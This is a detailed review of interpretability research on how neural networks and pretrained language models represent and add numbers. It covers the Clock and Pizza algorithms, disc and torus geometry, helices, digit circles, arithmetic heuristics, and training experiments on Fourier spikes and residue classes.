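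This account is well supported as a description of how networks combine frequencies, but it explains less about what happens within one frequency, where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be different implementations. The account is also hard to contradict. Networks that added modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact residue classes, while 100,000 networks that added modulo 91 showed no such tendency, and McCracken and colleagues count both results in its favour.

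### A disc or a torus

Much of the same group made a stronger claim in December 2025. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza architectures form the same shape within a single frequency, and that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

Their theorem concerns all the first-layer neurons that share one frequency. Write θ_a for wa and θ_b for wb. The input to a simple neuron expands to

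cos φ cos θ_a − sin φ sin θ_a + cos ψ cos θ_b − sin ψ sin θ_b

The phases are fixed for each neuron, so every neuron in the group receives a weighted sum of cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These four quantities describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which two independent angles locate each pair (a, b).

If φ = ψ in every neuron, the four quantities combine into two:

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

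This is twice the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, and the points fill a disc. By the theorem, with probability 1, the group's inputs form the disc if the two phases always match and the torus otherwise.

It assumes that the neurons are simple, that φ and ψ have the same probability distribution, and that the phases vary enough between neurons. (Read literally, the last condition requires the phase pairs to fill an area, which excludes the disc, because matching phases lie on a line. The algebra for the disc only needs phases that differ from neuron to neuron.)

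The Clock would need neurons that receive waves in a + b, which a sum of separate waves in a and b cannot contain. The theorem's first assumption therefore rules out the Clock, so the case against the Clock depends on whether the neurons in real networks are simple.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They took one frequency from each, 17 for the Pizza and 21 for the Clock, and applied PCA to the neurons' inputs over all pairs. In both networks, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A Clock's circle also lies in a plane, so the evidence that distinguishes the algorithms is the filled interior, not the percentage of variance. A feedforward network that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added gave four components of about 25 percent each, as expected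 for a torus.

In both published networks, the neurons at these frequencies were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm.

### Holes and phases across many networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then used persistent homology to compute the shapes' Betti numbers, which count holes, with 100 random starts for each design.

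| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs. Feedforward networks that add the embeddings did too, while those that concatenate them formed tori. In later layers and in the logits, the shapes were mainly circles, with some discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues inspected some of the discs in the logits by hand and found that each was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

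For a larger comparison, they trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. After they relabelled the inputs to give every neuron the same frequency, neurons with matching phases peaked on the line a = b. Most neurons in the transformers and in the networks that add embeddings peaked on or near that line, while the peaks in the concatenating networks were widely scattered.

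They measured the distance between these distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. In an appendix, they applied the same statistic to gradient symmetricity, which they recalculated over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c.

| Designs compared | Discrepancy in peak locations | Discrepancy in gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 |
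| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Concatenated embeddings and constant attention | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| Concatenated embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.17 | 1.24 |

The two transformers differ only slightly in peak location, though the difference is statistically significant. They differ clearly in gradient symmetricity, and the appendix calls the gap of 0.78 a very strong difference. The individual scores overlap, so neither of the older measures is always enough to identify which kind of attention a network has. The appendix also concludes that both transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that they are nearly the same as networks that add embeddings.

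### What remains of the distinction

All sides agree that the embeddings form circles, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms have the same first step. The dispute is about what the attention and hidden layers compute, so analyzing the embeddings alone could not settle it.

There is strong evidence that transformers with constant attention use the Pizza algorithm. Their architecture forces them to add the embeddings, and Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons then double the angle. However, the expected output needs revising, because corrections at twice the frequency can hide the Pizza's characteristic weakness.

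The case for ordinary attention is less clear. The disc in the published Clock network is good evidence that its hidden layer receives mostly a sum of embeddings, at least at the frequency examined. But it doesn't explain the earlier finding that Model B's gradients are far from symmetric. A network that only added its embeddings would have symmetric gradients. The disc doesn't contradict this finding, because it shows the neurons' inputs at the 3,481 actual pairs, while a gradient measures the response to small changes in the embeddings.

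Circle isolation is the harder result to explain. A Pizza with only one circle should fail for nearly opposite inputs because it has no second circle to correct the errors, but Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran their PCA on the intact network. Repeating it on Model B after circle isolation would show whether the attention layer can turn a single circle into waves in a + b.

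Their own results do not fully rule out the Clock. They report that under ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons contain a term in a + b as well as the separate waves, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues state that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. On this reading, the two algorithms are stages or components of one computation.

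In the network of Nanda and colleagues, attention heads multiply waves at two of the five frequencies. At the other three, the products come mainly from the hidden layer, as they would in a Pizza. A single label for the whole network would hide this difference between its circles.

The dispute matters beyond addition because it bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from one network applies to others. The Clock and the Pizza had served as a counterexample, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that their results remove it. The results do weaken the counterexample, but similar shapes in the first layer do not establish that every later step is the same.

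Later papers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task can have several solutions, but also cites McCracken and colleagues as having unified them. In their 2026 work on how frequencies compete, He and colleagues cite both original papers for the general idea that networks turn addition into rotation on a circle. They focus on how neurons with matched phases combine into a complete algorithm.

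## Helices for numbers in pretrained language models

Many language models trained on text place numbers on circles. There is no obvious reason for this, since ordinary addition does not wrap around and text contains numbers mostly in dates, prices and quantities.

### Waves that follow the last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its vocabulary has a single token for each number from 0 to 520, so they could apply the Fourier transform to the number embeddings, as others had done in small networks. The spectrum had peaks for waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each period fits into 10 a whole number of times, so these waves depend only on a number's last digit. Other pretrained models had similar peaks. The same architecture trained from scratch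 on addition alone had none, so the peaks come from pretraining on text.

To study the layers after the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 percent of new questions correctly. They then removed either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from what the layers contribute to the logits.

| Waves removed | Accuracy, removed from attention | Accuracy, removed from feedforward layers | Accuracy, removed from both |
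|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the feedforward layers, the answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, so their last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6. The slow waves therefore give the rough size of the answer, and the fast waves determine its last digit.

In a further experiment, GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) reached only 54 percent accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100 percent in all five runs with frozen embeddings from pretraining. This shows that pretrained embeddings help, but not that the waves are the reason, because pretrained embeddings differ from random ones in many other ways.

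Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, also worked with raw embeddings. They fitted a probe made of sine and cosine waves to most of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested it on the rest. In nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, the probe identified the held-out numbers with very high accuracy, but it identified none when the embeddings were shuffled. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. That model still got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so accurate addition does not require a clear wave pattern in the embeddings.

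The waves may still help the models that have them. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern, and the error rate on additions involving the numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent.

### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

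Their formula describes hidden states, the vectors at a token's position after a given layer. For the number a, the hidden state is approximately

h_a = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fitted matrix that assigns each value a direction in the hidden space. A line combined with one circle is an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. (The sine for T = 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight values do any work.)

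| Number | Position on the line | Angle, T = 2 | Angle, T = 5 | Angle, T = 10 | Angle, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133° |
| 38 | 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 137° |
| 47 | 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169° |

The numbers 37 and 47 share three of the four angles because they end in the same digit. They differ in their position along the line and their angle on the slowest circle.

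Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this structure in the output of GPT-J's first layer rather than in its embeddings, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for arithmetic. In that output, the first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100. The spectrum suggested periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because its component was strong and partly because people write numbers in decimal. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, so the spectrum alone would be weak evidence for the formula.

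### Replacing hidden states with the formula

Better evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces a vector inside a running model. If the input is 12 + 30, for example, Kantamneni and Tegmark would insert the formula's vector for 37 at the position of the 12 and measure how far the logit of 67 rises. They compared this with inserting the real vector for 37, and with other approximations. The table gives the rise for GPT-J at the layer where each method worked best.

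| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

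For addition, the nine-value helix had 86 percent of the effect of the real 4,096-value vector. The helix's linear part added little, which makes sense because the circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden states harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

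The helix does worse than principal components in division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number representations must contain something else that those tasks use. The helix also fit much better after the first layer than on the raw embeddings, so a clean helix in the middle of a model does not guarantee one in its embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a related difference in a small Llama model. A probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the other middle layers, but not on the first and last, where information about a number was spread over many more features.

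### A Clock for ordinary addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm. For 37 + 47, the angles on the circle of period 10 add to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the angle of 4. On the circle of period 100, they add to 302°, the angle of 84. Since 84 and 184 have the same angle on each of these circles, the model also needs the line or some other representation of size to distinguish them.

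In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Patching supports this order. At some layers, the nine-value helix for a + b replaced the last token's hidden state better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves to the inputs of the most important 1 percent of neurons, and using these fits in place of the real inputs preserved about 75 percent of the performance.

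This account does not establish how the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the products of waves that the Clock requires. A helix for a + b would appear in any model that worked out the sum and then represented it like other numbers, and the Pizza also ends with waves in a + b. The patching results establish the form of the input and the output, but not that the process between them is a Clock. The helix for a + b was also a weaker substitute for the hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think may use modified algorithms.

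The helix explains the model's mistakes. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low 46 percent of the time and 10 too high 28 percent of the time. An answer that is off by 10 matches the right one on three circles and is only 36° away on the fourth. If all four circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score only 1.12.

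A model may use circles, even though a line seems simpler, because neighbouring numbers on a line are so close together that small errors are enough to mix them up. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The fit was excellent (R² of 0.997), but for sums up to 100 this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, compared with over 80 percent for GPT-J.

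### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange weekdays and months in circles, as the theory of word co-occurrence predicts. They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2, which also has the circles, answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

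To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the plane in which the days or months form a circle. For example, at the position of the word "Monday", they moved the point in this plane to where another day lies and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. It usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components. They also moved the point to places between the days and inside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

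A probe can find a plane that fits its labels but that the model doesn't use, so the researchers repeated the test with a plane found without day labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane produced a logit change of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. At layer 6, it still worked, while the probe from layer 8 had no useful effect.

The circle therefore contains enough information for the later layers to identify the day in the question. But the intervention changes an input, and it would have the same result if the model converted the day into an ordinary number before adding. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does this. They could change the answer by swapping a small part of the last token's hidden state from layer 18 onwards, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. When the model named the wrong month, moving its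 internal sum into an addition problem still produced the correct total in 63 percent of cases, so many mistakes must arise when the model converts the total into a month. These results for Llama do not establish whether Mistral also converts the day into a number before adding.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested questions in which the model must infer the interval, such as "If one event runs from January to March, when does an equally long event that starts in May end?" They averaged hidden states over many questions to separate the part that depends on each pair of months from the part that depends on all three.

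In Llama-3.1-8B, the part for each pair of months was neatly ordered by the interval between them. The answer depends on only one of these intervals, January to March in the example. Removing the part for that pair around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the parts for the other two pairs barely changed it. Control prompts suggest that such order can arise merely because the months appear together. Arora and colleagues found the same progression in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, so the order in the other two pairs is a clear case of geometry that looks relevant but that capable models do not use.

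### A circle for each decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store a number as separate digits. Their first evidence is the errors models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, its error rate was 6 percent if the units differed, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a line, the error rate should be lowest for the hundreds.

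They then trained one circular probe for each digit. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered all the digits with 91 percent accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because neighboring positions are 0.18° apart on a circle of 2,000 values and 36° apart on a circle of ten digits. Noise that would ruin the single-circle probe would therefore have little effect on the digit probes.

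The digit probes also cannot distinguish this encoding from the helix. For the units digit, the two are identical, since both use a circle of period 10. For the tens digit, the helix has a smooth circle of period 100, on which the numbers 30 to 39 run from 108° to 140.4°. If a probe rotates the circle back by 16.2°, they run from 91.8° to 124.2°, and all ten are closer to digit 3, at 108°, than to any other digit. The numbers at each end of this range are only 1.8° from the boundary with the next digit, so with noise, errors on the smooth circle should be concentrated at numbers ending in 0 or 9. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the digits are encoded separately.

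Levy and Geva also flipped a digit's circle at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, which should change the digit by 5. For the input 375 + 0, flipping the tens digit should give 325. The output was exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, and close to it in about half. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The digit circles affect the answer, but the model must also have other information about the number.

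Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found stronger evidence in the later layers. They identified groups of feedforward neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds digit, then replaced one group's activity with its activity from another problem. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, this produced the intended answer in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. About 60 percent of the neurons in each layer belong to one of the groups, and the main tests used only sums without carrying.

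### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't do arithmetic by one coherent procedure. They examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including two that Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

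Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an input is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Each rule raises the logits of many answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because several rules raise it at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

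They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B to at least one such rule. A match required an overlap of 60 percent between the inputs that activate the neuron and those that fit the rule. When they switched off all neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on questions the rule applied to than on others. This is good evidence that the neurons have specialised effects. It does not show that the rules are unrelated, because a neuron that follows a wave of period 10 would also match a rule about remainders.

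### How far the accounts agree

The three accounts partly describe the same thing at different scales. A wave of period 10 tracks the last digit, and a neuron active only near the wave's peak acts as a rule such as "the sum ends in 3, 4 or 5". Errors of exactly 10 fit both the helix and the digit account. The heuristics account also allows them, if the rules for the last digit work and those for the size fail, but it does not specifically predict them. Its advantage is covering multiplication and division, where the helix is a poorer substitute for the real hidden states.

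Researchers disagree mainly about whether the neurons form an organised whole. To test this, Feucht and colleagues searched layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that write to the directions carrying the answer. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of that feedforward layer. Accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 percent when they switched off these neurons, but only to 86 percent when they switched off all the others in the layer.

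The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. A single neuron in the period-5 group looks like a heuristic, but together the group's neurons compute a remainder. When the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00, their outputs add up to a vector that points to 2, the remainder of 22 divided by 5.

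The layer could also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, because each neuron in Llama's gated feedforward layers multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about hours, one neuron's first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the two factors respond to different inputs in this way on weekday, month and hour questions. On plain addition, both factors respond to both numbers, so the Clock's formula has still not been directly confirmed there.

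This is strong evidence for organised periodic computation in one layer of one model, and it weakens the claim that the heuristics are an unordered collection. It does not exclude the model also computing the answer in other ways. When Feucht and colleagues steered the sum by moving points around the circles, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get a clear effect. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that heuristics and exact computation coexist in one model.

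A model can represent numbers accurately on circles without having a general method of addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used a linear probe to look for remainders of the inputs and of the sum in a model's hidden states. The representations of these remainders improved, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Longer numbers are harder both to represent and to add, so the result does not show whether the representation or the addition failed.

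## Training experiments that separate shape from function

Deleting a circle from a trained network can show whether the network depends on it, but not what produced the circle or whether the network could have learned the task without one. To study those questions, researchers change one part of training, such as the data or which weights to train, and compare the results. Tang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they shuffled the labels, which weakened the loops in their embeddings.

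### Fourier spikes and residue classes

Zhou and colleagues found spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether such peaks mean that a model has grouped numbers by remainder. They compared two properties of the embeddings. The spectrum has a spike at period T if the power there is higher than at neighbouring frequencies. The residue classes modulo T are linearly separable if a linear probe can determine a number's remainder on division by T from its embedding.

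Write Φ_T for the total power at period T and its harmonics (the periods T/2, T/3 and so on), with each Fourier sum divided by √N for N numbers. If T divides N, then

Φ_T / N = average of |μ_r − μ|² over the classes r

where μ_r is the average embedding in class r and μ is the average of all the embeddings. The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are. It contains no information about how widely the numbers in a class scatter around their average.

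The theorem of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
- For any T and any amount of power, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which every linear classifier does barely better than chance.

The first part holds for logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, but not for every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a linear classifier that labels negative values "even" and positive values "odd" gets four of the six right.

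For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct one-dimensional embeddings:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The last factor is the number of whole times that T fits into n. A sets the distance between classes, and B spreads out the numbers within each class. Here are the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 7 for T = 2 and A = 1, with a small and a large B:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
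|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With B = 0.1, a boundary at 0.6 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 1.5, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single boundary classifies more than five of the eight correctly. The odd average is 1 above the even average in both rows, so the power at period 2 is Φ_2 = 2 in both.

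With T classes, a linear classifier can cut the line into at most T intervals. If the classes alternate, each interval contains nearly equal counts of every class, so the accuracy on N numbers is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. For T = 10 and N = 1,000, this limit is 10.9 percent.

A spike appears only where the power is higher than at the neighbouring frequencies. With B = 2, the formula gives e(n) = n, a plain number line. Its power at period 2 is still 2, but the power at the neighbouring frequencies is 2.3, so there is no spike.

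Noisy embeddings can have a clear Fourier spike even when the classes aren't separable. Suppose 1,000 numbers have random one-dimensional embeddings, shifted up for even numbers and down for odd ones by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The Fourier sum adds up these shifts over all 1,000 numbers, so the power at period 2 is roughly ten times the power elsewhere. A probe classifies each number separately as even or odd, and it would be right only about 54 percent of the time.

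### A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several language models with roughly 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token with a 1,024-dimensional embedding. A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 points in that many dimensions, so they tested every probe on numbers left out of its training data.

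They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Scores are percentages, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect classification. The transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10, which means the probe found the last digit of about 87 percent of the unseen numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, stayed at chance for every T, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

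Fu and colleagues explain the gap using the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them. In the direction that maximizes it, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. Within each class, the LSTM's embeddings also varied far more in some directions than in others, which can hide a periodic signal if the signal lies in the noisiest directions.

With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the LSTM produced a much more even scatter, and κ rose to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10. Changing the architecture can therefore make the classes separable without changing the data.

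Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the training text. The spectrum of these counts already has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the counts. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have similar spikes, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned arithmetic.

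Fu et al. list Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies to inferences from spectra alone, but Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. also removed frequencies from the computation and measured how much performance dropped.

A low probe score can also mislead, because the embeddings may contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A number's remainder modulo 10 determines its remainder modulo 5, yet the transformer scored 85.4 for T = 10 and only 63.5 for T = 5. The gap is probably due to the probe being linear. On a circle of period 10, numbers ending in 3 and 8 lie opposite each other, so a linear probe cannot group them without including some of the numbers in between.

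### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and its optimiser fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training data.

| Change | What remains | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | Text and some nearby numbers | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | Medium-range context | 72.0 |
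| At most two numbers visible together | Text and one other number | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | Text around each number | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | The previous token | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | Order of the numbers, without their text | 28.8 |
| Each number resampled independently | How common each number is | Chance |

All the networks had nearly the same spikes. Resampling destroys every relationship between a number and its context, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes. Separable classes need context, and the model can learn part of what it needs from the words around a number and part from other numbers nearby. Neither source alone comes close to the full score.

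When Fu and colleagues trained both transformers further, the one first trained on the original data also learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one first trained on resampled numbers. This does not show that separable classes caused the difference, because resampling also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text.

The optimiser had a smaller effect. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's κ for T = 10 from 85.4 to 72.1, but raised κ for Mamba-2, another recurrent network, from 76.7 to 80.1. In the transformer, spikes and separability both grew gradually throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

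### Splitting numbers into tokens

Arithmetic can also produce separable classes, depending on how the model divides numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers on addition alone. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, and each token held three digits. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

In 647,812 + 205,390, the last tokens add to 812 + 390 = 1,202, so the model has to write 202 and carry 1. The first tokens then give 647 + 205 + 1 = 853. Writing the last token of the answer is addition modulo 1,000, even though the task is ordinary addition. In the single-token task, the sum never reaches 1,000, so the examples don't favour modulo 1,000 over modulo 1,111.

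In the nine-digit task, the spectra had sharp spikes and the probes were nearly perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. A probe that mapped the embeddings onto a circle identified the last digit of 84 percent of unseen numbers. In the single-token task, the spectra varied with the optimiser and the random seed, probes stayed near chance, and the circular probe was correct for 11 percent. One of the two AdamW runs generalised.

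The two tasks differ in more than tokenisation, since the single-token task has only about 500,000 pairs and each appeared about a thousand times in training. Another experiment kept the task fixed at six-digit addition and changed the tokeniser. Three-digit tokens again produced the spikes and separable classes, while six-digit tokens produced neither. This is better evidence for the role of tokenisation, though a six-digit tokeniser also needs up to a million number tokens, so each one appears much less often in training.

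The base of the number system determined which classes formed. After training on six-digit addition, probes were perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 split into coprime factors (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), but 16 does not.

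The explanation seems incomplete, because networks that add modulo 113 learn circles even though 113 is prime and doesn't split either. The base-16 model could have learned circles that remainder probes don't detect. For instance, if tokens lie around a circle in numerical order, even and odd numbers alternate, and a linear probe cannot separate them.

### Training only the embeddings and the output layer

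In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and feedforward layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. They trained the model on addition modulo 199, using 95 percent of the pairs. Across ten runs, the median accuracy on unseen pairs was 100 percent.

They also tried training fewer parts:

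| Trained parts | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings and output layer | 100% | 100% |
| Token and position embeddings | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Output layer | 47.9% | 0.4% |

Random guessing would give 0.5 percent. The embeddings formed a circle in the first and third principal components, so the usual plot of the first two components might not have shown it.

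Random layers can support this task because a nonlinear layer turns sums of waves into products. A wide random layer produces thousands of these products, and the trained output layer can combine the useful ones. Width seems essential. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, networks with frozen inner layers were right only 1.3 percent of the time, while fully trained networks reached 97.2 percent.

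Zhong and Andreas propose that training finds embeddings that confine the computation to a few dimensions in which the random inner layers already do something useful. They call this subspace selection. Ten principal directions held 73 percent of the variance in the embeddings of a network whose inner layers were random and frozen, compared with 42 percent in a fully trained network. On a task with no pattern to exploit, where each of about 262,000 pairs of tokens had a random answer, the network with frozen inner layers memorised only 4.5 percent of the answers, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5 percent.

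It is less clear which algorithm the addition network uses. Its gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance were both 0.88, which Zhong and Andreas consider consistent with a Clock. But its gradient symmetricity is closer to the published Pizza network's, and a Pizza whose errors are well corrected can also have a high distance irrelevance. Zhong and Andreas themselves use three two-dimensional copies of the Pizza to argue that six dimensions are enough for the task.

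The inner layers of this network learned nothing, so its circle cannot result from a circuit that training built in them. The network may still compute with angles, because its embeddings adapted to layers that could already process them. An observer who saw only the embeddings could not distinguish this network from one whose inner layers had learned to use the circle.

The inner weights can help show whether training shaped the hidden layer as well as the embeddings. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, most hidden neurons were tuned to a single frequency, whereas a random neuron would respond to all the frequencies at once. This is evidence that training shaped the hidden layer too. Zhong and Andreas caution more generally that inspecting a network's weights without observing its behavior on natural inputs may reveal little about what it has learned.

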